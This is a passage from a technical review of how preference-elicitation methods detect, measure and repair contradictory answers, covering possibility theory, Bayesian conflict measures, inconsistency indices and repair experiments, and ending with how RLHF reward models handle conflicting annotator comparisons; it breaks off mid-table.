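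Taking the minimum can also waste answers that play no part in a contradiction. Suppose the person adds "fish over ham" with certainty 0.6. This agrees with "duck over ham" and would raise the lower limit on the flavour weight from 0.7 to 0.75. But weights between 0.7 and 0.75 already have grade 0.3, and the new answer cannot lower any grade below 0.4, so nothing changes. Gaudillier and colleagues call this the drowning effect. They also consider drawing conclusions from any consistent group of answers, which loses less information. However, two such groups can support opposite conclusions, and finding a suitable group is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

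Adam and Destercke suggest that an analyst could give every answer the same fixed certainty, *α*, and combine the answers with the minimum, so that people don't have to say how sure they are. This can detect a contradiction, but afterwards every set of weights conflicts with at least one answer and has the same grade, 1 − *α*. The grades then no longer favour any set of weights over another, just as before the first question.

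With the product and a fixed certainty of 0.7, each set of weights has a grade of 0.3 to the power of the number of answers it violates, so the ranking is the same as from counting mistakes. The grade also matches the Bayesian likelihood for a constant error rate of about 23%, apart from a scaling factor, because a wrong answer is then 0.3 times as probable as a correct one. The important difference from the Bayesian approach is that the software uses no prior and looks at worst cases instead of averages over all the weights.

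### Regret averaged over levels of certainty

To make a recommendation, the software considers one feasible set for each level of certainty. The set at level *a* contains all weights with a grade of at least *a*, so the sets grow as the level falls. If the distinct grades from highest to lowest are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₙ*, with *a*₁ = 1 and *aₙ*₊₁ = 0, the averaged regret of alternative *x* is

EMR(*x*) = the sum over *i* of (*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*₊₁) × (the maximum regret of *x* over the set at level *aᵢ*).

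The software recommends the alternative with the lowest averaged regret. After "fish over duck" with certainty 0.7, the set at level 1 contains flavour weights up to 2/3 and counts for 0.7 of the average. The set at level 0.3 contains all weights and counts for 0.3. The maximum regret of cheese is 0.67 over the first set and 5 over the second, so its averaged regret is 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.97. Ham has an averaged regret of 2.3, so the software recommends cheese.

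If the person is fully certain of every answer, there is only one set, and it gets all the weight in the average. The formula then gives ordinary minimax regret, which is 0.67 for cheese.

When the grades contradict each other, the sets at the highest levels are empty. Adam and Destercke assign these empty sets a regret of zero. The table continues the example, using the product and adding a correct answer, "duck over fish", with certainty 0.7.

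| Stage | Inconsistency | Recommendation | Averaged regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0 | Ham | 3 | 2 |
| After "fish over duck" | 0 | Cheese | 1.97 | 3.6 |
| After "duck over ham" | 0.7 | Duck, fish or ham (tied) | 0.9 | 0, 1.4 or 2 |
| After "duck over fish" | 0.7 | Duck | 0.27 | 0 |

The averaged regret is misleading on its own, as the third row shows. It falls from 1.97 to 0.9 just as the answers start to contradict each other, because 70% of the average now comes from empty sets. If the software divided all the grades by the highest one, so that the best weights had grade 1 again, the regret would be 3, the same as before the first question. If it used the minimum instead of the product, the last answer would change nothing and the three-way tie would remain.

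### Guarantees and their conditions

Adam and Destercke prove that the averaged regret never rises while the answers remain consistent, and that it is never lower than the minimax regret that hard constraints would give for the same questions and answers. If a person answers everything correctly, the averaged regret is a valid upper limit on the actual loss, because the true weights keep grade 1 and so belong to the set at every level.

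They describe the averaged regret as an upper bound on the actual loss when there are no inconsistencies, and add that errors break this connection. However, the bound can fail even when the answers are consistent. After the single mistaken answer "fish over duck", the averaged regret is 1.97 but the actual loss is 3.6. Still, if at least 70% of the people who give this answer with this certainty are right, their average loss from getting cheese is at most 1.97. This guarantee resembles that of a Bayesian method but requires only a lower bound on the answer's reliability, not a full probability distribution.

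The method's practical advantage is that it keeps asking questions when a method with hard constraints would stop. It uses the current-solution strategy with averaged regret. Suppose every answer has certainty 0.7. After "fish over duck", the software recommends cheese and asks "cheese or duck?". The person correctly says duck, which leaves only weights from 0.643 to 0.667 at grade 1. Ham is best for these weights, so a method with hard constraints would recommend it with zero regret and stop. The possibilistic method also recommends ham, but with an averaged regret of 0.9, because the other weights still have grade 0.3. It therefore asks "ham or duck?", and the correct answer exposes the contradiction.

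### The 2021 experiments

Adam and Destercke tested the method on simulated people in 200 runs per setting. Each run had 30 random alternatives with scores from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The simulated people tended to care mainly about one or two criteria.

When all answers were correct, higher certainty made the averaged regret fall faster, as expected. Regret also fell faster with the product than with the minimum, which Adam and Destercke suspect may be too cautious.

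In the second experiment, people answered correctly 70% of the time and at random the other 30%. Since a random answer is right half the time, about 15% of all answers were wrong. The software used the product and a fixed certainty. A run ended when the software detected a contradiction, when the averaged regret reached zero, or after 15 questions.

| Certainty assumed | Mean actual loss | 95% confidence interval |
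|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

With a certainty of 0.7, the loss was less than half that of minimax regret. The software detected some contradictions as early as the third question, although it was not checking for them.

The stopping rule complicates the comparison. Runs with a certainty below 1 stopped at the first contradiction. Runs with hard constraints never reached one, so they kept accepting wrong answers until the regret was zero or the questions ran out. The results show that stopping at a contradiction is better than continuing with hard constraints, but not that the possibilistic method can recover from a mistake by asking more questions. Adam and Destercke left how to handle detected inconsistencies to later work, and their comparison didn't include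 a Bayesian method or any other method that tolerates errors.

Destercke's 2026 keynote, *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, graphs the actual loss over successive questions in 100 simulations. When the method assumed full certainty, the loss grew as mistakes accumulated. An assumed certainty of 0.9 limited the loss, 0.7 worked well, and 0.5 only slowed the method slightly. An analyst who has to guess the certainty should therefore guess low. Destercke acknowledges that these people were simulated too.

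### Detecting a wrong preference model

The third experiment tested whether inconsistency can reveal that a weighted sum is the wrong model. Some simulated people answered entirely at random. Others used ordered weighted averaging, either with about 85% of the weight on an alternative's worst score or with weights drawn evenly across the ranks. The software assumed a weighted sum throughout and continued for up to 15 questions even after a contradiction.

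Average inconsistency clearly identified the random answers and the people who cared mostly about the worst score. The remaining group took longer to detect because their preferences were often close to a simple average of the scores, which a weighted sum can reproduce. This delay does little harm, since the wrong model then behaves almost like the right one.

Using this test on a single person would be harder. With the product and a certainty of 0.7 for each answer, inconsistency is 0.7 if the best-fitting weights violate one answer, 0.91 if they violate two and 0.97 if they violate three, however many questions the person has answered. At a 15% error rate, someone whose preferences follow a weighted sum makes about two mistakes in 15 answers, so they too can reach an inconsistency of 0.91. The experiment avoided this problem by comparing averages over many people. *Handling inconsistency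 caused by a inadequate preferential model choice* studies what happens when the software changes the model during the elicitation.

### Belief functions

Before they used possibility theory, Destercke and his colleagues worked with belief functions, which divide a total of 1 among sets of weights instead of individual weights. *A generic belief function model to handle multi-criteria preferences* (Destercke, 2017) assigns a share of *α* to the set of weights that agree with an answer and the remaining 1 − *α* to the set of all weights. To combine two answers, the software multiplies the shares and intersects the sets. In the sandwich example, the two conflicting answers have no weights in common, so the empty set receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which measures the conflict.

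Destercke proposes using the conflict to choose a preference model. The software starts with the simplest type of model and moves to more flexible types until the conflict falls below a threshold. His example contains an error. He reports a conflict of 0.486 among three statements about how much physics, mathematics and French should count towards a student's mark, but weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 satisfy all three, so the conflict should be zero.

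*Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019) extended minimax regret with belief functions. Adam and Destercke later preferred possibility theory because it needs less computation. The sets at different levels of certainty are nested, so the software can reuse many of its calculations, and the number of sets grows more slowly than with belief functions.

### Can probability reveal inconsistency?

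Adam and Destercke argue that Bayesian methods typically can't detect inconsistency because they rescale the probabilities after every answer. This is true of the posterior on its own. After the answers "fish over duck" and "duck over ham", the posterior hardly depends on the assumed error rate, although the contradiction should be far more surprising if people rarely make mistakes.

But the software has to calculate the probability of the answers before dividing by it, and that probability does show the difference. With a uniform prior, the two answers together have a probability of 8.7% at an error rate of 10% and only 1.0% at an error rate of 1%. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* treats probabilities as belief functions that assign all their weight to single points, and uses this to explain that the rescaling factor is the Bayesian counterpart of the one used with belief functions.

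Researchers have used it to find errors for decades. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, compare the joint probability of several findings with the product of their separate probabilities:

conflict = log₂ [P(*x*) × P(*y*) × … / P(*x*, *y*, …)].

Findings that support each other should be more probable together than if they were unrelated, so a positive value suggests a conflict. At a 10% error rate, the value is 1.3 for "fish over duck" and "duck over ham", and −1.0 for the compatible answers "duck over fish" and "duck over ham".

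Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on a medical diagnostic system. They entered the findings that an expert had given as normal for a healthy muscle, and the conflict was 23.3. The calculation pointed to one group of findings, and the expert realised he had given 200 microvolts for a value that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5. An analyst can trace a conflict further by removing individual findings and recalculating, and *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* presents a faster way to do this.

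Deciding when a probability is low enough to cause concern is harder. Laskey (1991) explains in *Conflict and Surprise* that any particular combination of many answers is improbable, so the software needs something to compare its probability with. She constructs an example in which Jensen's measure is positive 55% of the time even though the model is correct, but she also shows that a correct model is unlikely to produce very large values.

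One possible comparison is Habbema's surprise index from 1976, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. Habbema suggested treating an outcome as suspicious if its index falls below a threshold between 1% and 10%. The two conflicting sandwich answers are the least probable of the four possible combinations, so their index is 8.7%, which is suspicious at a 10% threshold but not at 1%. An exact calculation for 20 answers would involve over a million combinations, but software can estimate the index by using the model to simulate people's answers.

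Laskey suggests comparing the model with a deliberately crude alternative, which in the sandwich example could be that the person tosses a coin for every answer. The two conflicting answers are 2.9 times as probable under coin-tossing as under the weighted-sum model with a 10% error rate. Once the person has answered the other four questions correctly, the two explanations fit about equally well, and each further correct answer favours the weighted sum by a factor of about 1.8. With the possibilistic measure, however, later answers can never reduce the inconsistency.

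Possibilistic inconsistency is zero exactly when some weights fit every answer, whatever the prior. A Bayesian check tests whether the answers are more contradictory than the assumed error rate predicts. It depends on the prior and can flag someone whose answers are consistent but unusual. The Bayesian check is often more useful for a person who makes occasional mistakes, because some contradiction is normal in a long questionnaire. Software can also use both, since the linear programming test for a contradiction works on answers collected with any method.

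### The case for possibility and its limits

In his keynote, Destercke argues that a system for representing preferences should be able to express degrees of certainty, ignorance and inconsistency. Sets can express all three, but only as present or absent. Probabilities have degrees, but he thinks they handle ignorance and inconsistency poorly.

His example of ignorance has six possible weights, three of them above 0.55. If all six are equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the true weight is above 0.55. Adding 0.5 as a seventh candidate lowers this chance to 43%, although nobody has learned anything about the person. With possibility grades, it remains fully possible both that the weight is above 0.55 and that it is not, before and after the change. A Bayesian could reply that the list of candidates is an assumption, like any other part of the prior.

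Destercke also says that the minimum rule needs only a ranking of certainties, so it works with words such as "fairly sure", and that the computation it requires grows slowly. He adds that people could use the degrees of certainty to question a recommendation, because the software can show them which uncertain answers led to it. He describes this work as just beginning.

Destercke concedes several limits. In a consistent possibility distribution, every statement has either a possibility of 1 or a necessity of 0. The software can therefore represent "at least 70% certain" or "at most 30% likely", but not "between 40% and 60%". It also can't faithfully represent the statement that one thing is at least as probable as another. Ordinary probability is not a special case of possibility theory, so someone with good statistics about earlier customers can't simply carry them over. Finally, the theory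 inherits a very strong notion of inconsistency from logic, under which a single slip in a long questionnaire counts as a contradiction.

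## Measuring and repairing a contradictory set of answers

A contradiction can come from a single slip or from answers that are worthless throughout. Adam and Destercke's measure of inconsistency depends on how certain each answer was, and a Bayesian check depends on the prior. Statisticians and economists also have measures that need only the answers, or the answers and a preference model.

### Four measures of inconsistency

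In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are cycles among three alternatives. Suppose a person compares every pair of *n* alternatives once, and alternative *i* wins *aᵢ* of its comparisons. The number of circular triads is

*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *aᵢ*(*aᵢ* − 1)/2 over all alternatives.

The formula counts the trios that contain a cycle by subtracting the trios in which one alternative beats the other two from the total, because every trio without a cycle has exactly one such winner. Suppose the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 answers all six sandwich questions and gets only "duck or ham?" wrong. Duck, fish and ham win two comparisons each and cheese wins none, so *d* = 4 − 3 = 1.

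Houtman and Maks proposed a different measure in 1985, which works with any preference model. It is the size of the largest subset of answers that the model can reproduce, often divided by the total number of answers:

HM = (size of the largest consistent subset) / (number of answers).

The table applies both measures to the same person, whose true ranking is duck, fish, ham, cheese. In each row, they get one of the six questions wrong.

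| Wrong answer | Circular triads | Largest subset that fits a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ham over fish | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Fish over duck | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Cheese over ham | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Ham over duck | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Cheese over fish | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Cheese over duck | 2 | 5 of 6 |

Kendall's count misses every mistake between neighbours in the person's ranking, because swapping two neighbours produces another consistent ranking. A mistake about duck and cheese, at opposite ends, produces two circular triads, which is the maximum for four sandwiches and twice the average for answers chosen by coin toss. The Houtman–Maks index detects two more of the mistakes because it also tests the weighted sum, but it counts a slip on a close question the same as an absurd answer.

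Some questionnaires ask how many times better one alternative is than another. Thomas Saaty, who developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process, introduced a consistency ratio for such answers in the 1970s. The software arranges the ratios in a square matrix and computes its largest eigenvalue, *λ*. This equals *n* if the ratios are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency ratio is

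CR = [(*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1)] / RI,

where RI is the average value of the expression in square brackets for random matrices, 0.58 for three alternatives in Saaty's tables. Saaty considered a ratio of up to 0.1 acceptable.

With three alternatives, *λ* = 1 + *q*^(1/3) + *q*^(−1/3), where *q* is the ratio implied by two of the answers divided by the ratio the person stated in the third. Someone who calls duck twice as good as fish and fish twice as good as ham implies that duck is four times as good as ham. If they instead say duck is three times as good as ham, *q* is 4/3, *λ* is 3.009 and the consistency ratio is only 0.008. If they say 1.5 times as good, the consistency ratio is 0.093, which still passes, so the threshold allows quite large contradictions.

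The economist Sydney Afriat developed his critical cost efficiency index for purchases. It measures how much money a person's choices appear to waste. Suppose someone has £10 to spend on each of two days:

- On the first day, sandwiches cost £1 and cakes £2, and they buy 2 sandwiches and 4 cakes.
- On the second day, sandwiches cost £2 and cakes £1, and they buy 4 sandwiches and 2 cakes.

On each day, the other day's purchase would have cost only £8. The person therefore seems to prefer each purchase to the other. Afriat's index is the largest number *e*, up to 1, that removes all such contradictions when we count a purchase as preferred to an alternative only if

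*e* × (the amount spent) is more than the alternative's cost at the time.

Here *e* is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once we ignore savings of up to 20%. The most costly contradiction determines the index, so one bad mistake in fifty purchases can give the same score as fifty bad mistakes. The Houtman–Maks index would distinguish the two cases.

### What a good score can hide

These scores mean little unless we know how often random answers would reach them. A person who tosses a coin for all six sandwich questions has no circular triads 37.5% of the time. Their answers fit a weighted sum perfectly 11% of the time, and at least five of the six fit one 50% of the time. Someone with a flavour weight of 0.9 and an error rate of 10% scores at least 5/6 about 93% of the time, which is less than twice as often as the coin-tosser. The coin-tosser is slightly more likely to score exactly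 5/6 (39% against 33%).

The two shopping days are an even weaker test. If the person had picked at random from everything that cost exactly £10, their purchases would have contradicted each other only one time in nine. For this reason, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that real people be compared with simulated random shoppers. If the random shoppers usually pass too, a perfect score is little evidence of orderly preferences.

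Easy questions inflate a score in the same way. In *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (2022), Adam and Destercke turn the four sandwiches into pizzas and add a cod-and-strawberry pizza that scores 2 for flavour and 4 for cheapness. The ham pizza and the cheese pizza each beat it on both criteria, so almost anyone would answer correctly when asked to compare either one with it. Adding these two questions would raise a Houtman–Maks index of 5/6 to 7/8 without making the other answers more reliable. An adaptive method that skips every comparison with a predictable answer can give anybody a perfect score.

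### Dropping or relaxing the fewest answers

The simplest systematic repair is to remove the smallest set of answers that restores consistency. In four of the five contradictory rows of the table above, the wrong answer is the only single answer whose removal does this. In the remaining row, the wrong answer is "ham over duck". Removing it leaves flavour weights of at least 0.75, where duck is best. Removing the correct answer "fish over ham" instead is an equally small repair, but it leaves weights between 0.667 and 0.7, so the recommendation changes to ham.

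In 2003, Mousseau and colleagues published two algorithms that list all the minimal repairs, from smallest to largest, up to a chosen number. A repair is minimal if restoring any of the removed answers would bring the contradiction back. The person then picks a repair from the list.

Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, show how to weaken answers instead of deleting them. People answer by sorting alternatives into ordered categories. If someone has put an alternative in category 5, the software can relax this to "category 4 or 5". Slack variables also weaken answers, but a slack of 0.2 points is much harder to explain to the person who gave the answer.

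In their example, a decision maker sorts 11 alternatives into five categories using seven criteria, and no set of parameters in the sorting model reproduces all the judgments. There are 11 minimal repairs. The first on the list widens five of the judgments, including one from "category 1" to "categories 1 to 4", which rules out only category 5. Even a minimal repair can therefore discard much of what the person said.

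Mousseau and colleagues also let people state how confident they are in each judgment. The software first looks for repairs that change only the least confident judgments, then allows changes to more confident ones, one level at a time. Alternatively, it can add up a penalty for every change, with higher penalties for more confident judgments. In the example, the decision maker is absolutely confident about one judgment. The first five repairs on the new list keep that judgment, but the top repair on the original list would have changed it, so a small repair isn't necessarily one the person would accept.

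Measures of inconsistency also can't be used to check whether a repair worked, because the remaining answers fit the model perfectly whichever ones the software drops.

### Maximal consistent subsets

The answers that remain after a minimal repair form a maximal consistent subset, which means that no dropped answer can return without a contradiction. Adam and Destercke illustrate this with four overlapping intervals, and these four sandwich answers have the same pattern:

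1. ham over cheese (flavour weight at least 0.5);
2. fish over cheese (at least 0.625);
3. fish over duck (at most 0.667);
4. duck over ham (at least 0.7).

Only answers 3 and 4 conflict, so the maximal consistent subsets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. The first allows weights from 0.625 to 0.667 and favours ham, while the second allows weights of 0.7 or more and favours duck. Both contain three answers, so we can't choose between them by size.

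The software can pick one subset, such as the one with the most certain answers, or more cautiously keep the weights from both. If it keeps both, minimax regret recommends duck, with a maximum regret of 0.75.

A related rule assumes that at least *ℓ* of the *k* answers are correct but, as Adam explains, does not specify which ones. With *ℓ* = 3 and *k* = 4, it keeps the same two ranges of weights. It amounts to the limit on the number of wrong answers that Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed.

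Listing the maximal consistent subsets becomes difficult when there are many answers. Twenty answers have 1,048,576 subsets, and even a search that avoids checking them all may have to produce a long list. For example, if ten questions each received two opposite answers and there are no other conflicts, every maximal consistent subset contains one answer from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. *Reasoning Under Inconsistency* (Benferhat et al., 1998) suggests converting the contradictory information in advance into a form from which it is easier to select one preferred subset.

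The sandwich example avoids this problem because each answer allows an interval of weights, and a program can find the subsets by moving along the line once. Adam and Destercke extended this fast method to boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For regions of other shapes, they use one box inside each region and one around it as approximations. This saves time but makes the resulting subsets approximate.

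The pattern of the subsets may also suggest what went wrong. In one of Adam and Destercke's examples, the person's preferences follow ordered weighted averaging, but the software models them as a weighted sum. Ordered weighted averaging behaves like one weighted sum for alternatives that score higher on the first criterion and like another for the rest. The answers therefore split into two separate subsets of about the same size, which suggests that the model is wrong.

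In another example, three of six answers are wrong, which is an extreme case because random answers would have the same expected error rate. The answers form four overlapping maximal subsets, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 6} and {1, 3, 6}, and no answer belongs to all of them. Adam and Destercke conclude that it is hard to identify individual mistakes, probably because each answer leaves a large set of possible weights. They suggest asking people to choose a favourite from three alternatives, which would provide more information per question.

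### An experiment with repair methods

*Handling inconsistency in (numerical) preferences using possibility theory* (Adam and Destercke, 2024) studies how to repair contradictory answers. In 2023, they presented *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion*, which compares the average utility lost with six methods. Destercke adds that the repair methods were applied to batches of 20 answers in 100 simulations.

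| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints | 0.125 |
| Possibilistic elicitation without repair | 0.037 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| A set number of correct answers assumed | 0.130 |
| Most certain maximal consistent subset | 0.046 |
| Best maximal consistent subset | 0.007 |

Naive correction lost almost twice as much as hard constraints with no repair. Adam and Destercke's poster doesn't define naive correction, so we can't tell which rule to avoid, but a simple example shows how a careless repair can do harm. Suppose the person wrongly says "fish over duck" and then correctly says "duck over ham". If the software reverses the second answer to remove the contradiction, both answers are now false and count against duck, and there is no longer a visible conflict between them.

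Assuming a set number of correct answers was about as bad as using hard constraints. Choosing the most certain subset was much better, but slightly worse than possibilistic elicitation without any repair. With 100 simulations, the difference of 0.009 could easily be chance, so the two methods may be equally good. No repair that software could carry out in practice beat leaving the contradiction in place and limiting the influence of every answer.

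Using the best subset of the answers reduced the loss to 0.007, less than a fifth of the possibilistic method's loss. Identifying that subset requires knowing the person's true preferences, and Destercke calls it an "unreachable gold standard". Still, the result shows that the 20 answers contained enough good information for an excellent recommendation, if the software could identify which answers to trust.

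Adam makes a similar distinction in his summary of the research. Methods that draw conclusions despite the inconsistency gave better recommendations, while repair methods indicated which answers were wrong, or at least how many. Repair may therefore be more useful for deciding which questions to ask again than for making recommendations.

### Changing the model instead

If the answers are right and the model is wrong, dropping answers removes the contradiction but leaves the model wrong. Adam and Destercke also tested having the software change the model after it detects an inconsistency.

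Adam and Destercke first simulated people for whom the criteria interact, for example because low cost matters more when quality is also high. The software started with a model without interactions. It detected an inconsistency in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after fifteen. Switching to the right type of model reduced the average loss in those cases only from 0.095 to 0.068. They suggest that the new model had too many unknown numbers for so few answers (2^*p* − 2 instead of *p* − 1 for *p* criteria), and that the software's questions didn't suit it. When the software detected no inconsistency, the loss was just 0.009, so the wrong model did little harm.

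In a second test, neither model had interactions and both had the same number of unknowns. Switching to the correct model reduced the loss from 0.103 to 0.006.

In both tests, the software switched to a model that was correct. With a real person, it would have to guess which model is correct. A more flexible model will always fit the answers at least as well, even if the person made a mistake. A model flexible enough to fit any set of answers would never reveal a contradiction, and it could not predict the answer to a new question.

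### Drawing conclusions without repair

The software can sometimes draw conclusions without deciding which answers are wrong. In the four-answer example, both maximal subsets support ham over cheese and fish over cheese, so the software can accept these conclusions and leave the conflict over duck unresolved.

Gaudillier and colleagues study less cautious rules for answers with degrees of certainty. Their example has four alternatives with scores on three criteria.

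| Score on | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Criterion 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Criterion 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The person makes three statements:

- criterion 1 is at least as important as criterion 2 (certainty 0.9);
- criterion 3 is at least as important as criterion 1 (certainty 0.8);
- *c* is at least as good as *b* (certainty 0.7).

Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. If the software used all three anyway, it would infer every possible statement with a certainty of at least 0.7, because no weights satisfy all three and so none could serve as a counterexample.

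One solution is to ignore every statement whose certainty is no higher than the level at which the contradiction arises, here 0.7. This leaves the first two statements, which imply that *a* is at least as good as *d*. In terms of the weights, this means that 6*w₁* − 7*w₂* + *w₃* is at least zero. We get this expression by adding seven copies of *w₁* − *w₂* to one copy of *w₃* − *w₁*. The conclusion has a certainty of 0.8, the lower of the two statements' certainties.

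This rule is fast because each consistency check is a linear programming problem, and the software can find the critical level by repeatedly halving the range of certainties. For 20 answers, that takes about five checks. The drawback is the drowning effect, in which the rule discards harmless answers along with the conflicting ones.

The more generous rule, which accepts a conclusion if any consistent group of statements supports it, avoids this loss. But here the second and third statements together imply that *d* is better than *a*, so both conclusions have support. One way to choose between them is to judge each group by its least certain statement, which favours *a* over *d* by 0.8 to 0.7. Gaudillier and colleagues think searching for supporting groups is feasible for small problems.

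Checking a supporting group is much easier than finding one. The software can present a set of weights that satisfies every statement in the group, which proves that the group is consistent. It can also present the multiples of the statements that add up to the conclusion. Both parts are necessary. For example, ten copies of the first statement, two of the second and one of the third also add up to the conclusion that *a* is at least as good as *d*, but no weights satisfy all three statements, so they are not a supporting group.

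### Showing the person the conflict

The person who gave the answers may remember misreading the menu, or may stand by both answers, and no algorithm has that information. Mousseau and colleagues argue that people need to know which judgments cause the conflict. A person who admits a mistake can correct it, but if they refuse to change any answer, the analyst should change the model.

For the sandwiches, the software could explain that "fish over duck" and "duck over ham" require different trade-offs between flavour and price, and ask the person to look at both again, but it shouldn't force them to reverse one. If they are no longer sure about fish and duck, they could say "unsure", and the software would drop "fish over duck". The flavour weight would then be at least 0.7, and the software would recommend duck.

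"About equal" is different because it still provides information. If it means the two sandwiches differ by at most 0.5 points, the flavour weight lies between 0.583 and 0.75. Adding the answer "duck over ham" narrows the range to 0.7 to 0.75, and duck is again the best choice. If "about equal" means a difference of at most 0.1 points, the contradiction remains. Software that offers this reply therefore has to choose a margin. It also shouldn't treat someone who can't compare two options as someone who finds them equally good.

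People may also notice a mistake in their answers only when they see the recommendation it produces. Destercke describes a possible dialogue in which the software recommends one alternative over another and the person finds this implausible. The software traces the recommendation to two earlier statements, with certainties of 0.8 and 0.3, and asks whether either was wrong. The person reverses the less certain statement, giving the new version a certainty of 0.6, and the recommendation changes.

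This kind of dialogue is still a proposal, but it could work even when the answers contain no contradiction, so it might catch mistakes that every measure of inconsistency misses. Destercke lists open questions, such as whether the software should show the person its most plausible statements, which might persuade them, or its weakest ones, which might expose an error. He also asks how to test such a system with real users.

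### Does revision uncover a preference or create one?

People often change their choices when they see a conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants incentives to report which standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when a choice broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to follow the axioms. The 2019 version of the paper reports that a majority did so, and concludes that most violations in the sample were mistakes.

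The rules were popular, but some participants may have endorsed them too readily. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six, but about 35% also selected at least one of the control rules included for comparison. Only 39% selected all six and none of the controls.

*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* builds on this design and also counts a choice as a mistake if the person later changes it to fit an endorsed rule. This assumes that the revised choice is closer to what the person wanted all along, but they may have changed it because the experiment drew attention to the conflict and being consistent seemed like the right thing to do. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

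If people construct their preferences while answering, a revised choice may be a new preference. Someone who has thought about the conflict and settled on an option still has a better reason to accept it than someone whose first answers happened to point to it. But if the preference is new, the revision isn't evidence that the earlier answer was an error, so it would be a mistake to estimate the person's error rate from it.

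An experiment could test whether revising conflicting answers uncovers a preference or creates one. Researchers could ask some participants to reconsider answers that don't conflict, to measure how often people change an answer simply because someone questions it. They could also ask everyone new questions about the same trade-offs a week later, without mentioning the rules or the earlier conflict. If revision uncovers a preference, the revised answers should predict the new ones better than the original answers do, and people who never saw their conflicts should shift towards the same preferences. If revision creates a preference, only the people who revised their answers should show the change.

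## Conflicting feedback from many people in AI training

Elicitation software can show someone two of their own conflicting answers and let them choose which one to keep. Companies that train language models seldom do this, because they collect comparisons from many annotators and pool them to fit a single model of what people prefer. When two pooled answers conflict, someone may have made a mistake, or two people may want different things.

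### How pooled answers train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two possible responses and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives every response a score, much like the utility of a sandwich. The logistic model converts the difference between two scores into the probability of each choice, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss to reduce is

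L = −log P(the chosen response over the other one).

The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, while limiting how far its behaviour changes. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since this training began, and trains the language model directly with the same loss.

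Contradictory labels don't stop either method. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 80 of them choose A. Hard constraints would allow only a tie, but the logistic loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 points more than B, which corresponds to an 80% probability of choosing A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this. Training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the actual proportions of choices in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces all the proportions, training will find it, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Otherwise, training still produces scores, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone that they don't match the data.

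### A cycle between groups

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as follows:

- A, then B, then C;
- B, then C, then A;
- C, then A, then B.

Two thirds of annotators might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent. One person's changing moods can produce the same pattern. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores for the three responses are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair. Although every annotator has a clear favourite, the model makes the same predictions as it would if they were all indifferent.

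The scores also depend on which pairs the developer collects. If nobody compares C with A, the reward model scores A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 points above C. Omitting the comparison of A with B instead puts B first, and omitting the comparison of B with C puts C first. Each of these models fits its own data exactly, so a good fit can't rule out a cycle that would appear if annotators compared the missing pair.

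Cycles also mean that software needs more feedback to recover from false answers when it has to produce a ranking. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) study software that repeatedly proposes a ranking of *n* items. Each time, a person points out two items in the wrong order, but up to *k* of these corrections may be false. If the software could predict each pair separately, by a weighted vote among all possible rankings, it would need at most about *n* log *n* + *k* rounds, up to a constant factor. But those predictions can form a cycle. If the software must propose a ranking every time, it needs about *n* log *n* + *nk* rounds, so each false correction can add *n* times as many rounds. False corrections add fewer rounds if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of *d* features, because *d* then replaces *n* in the second term.

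### Borda counting

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the instructions they followed. They prove that if the data contain every pair equally often, the pooled scores from the logistic fit rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

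This can produce surprising winners. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
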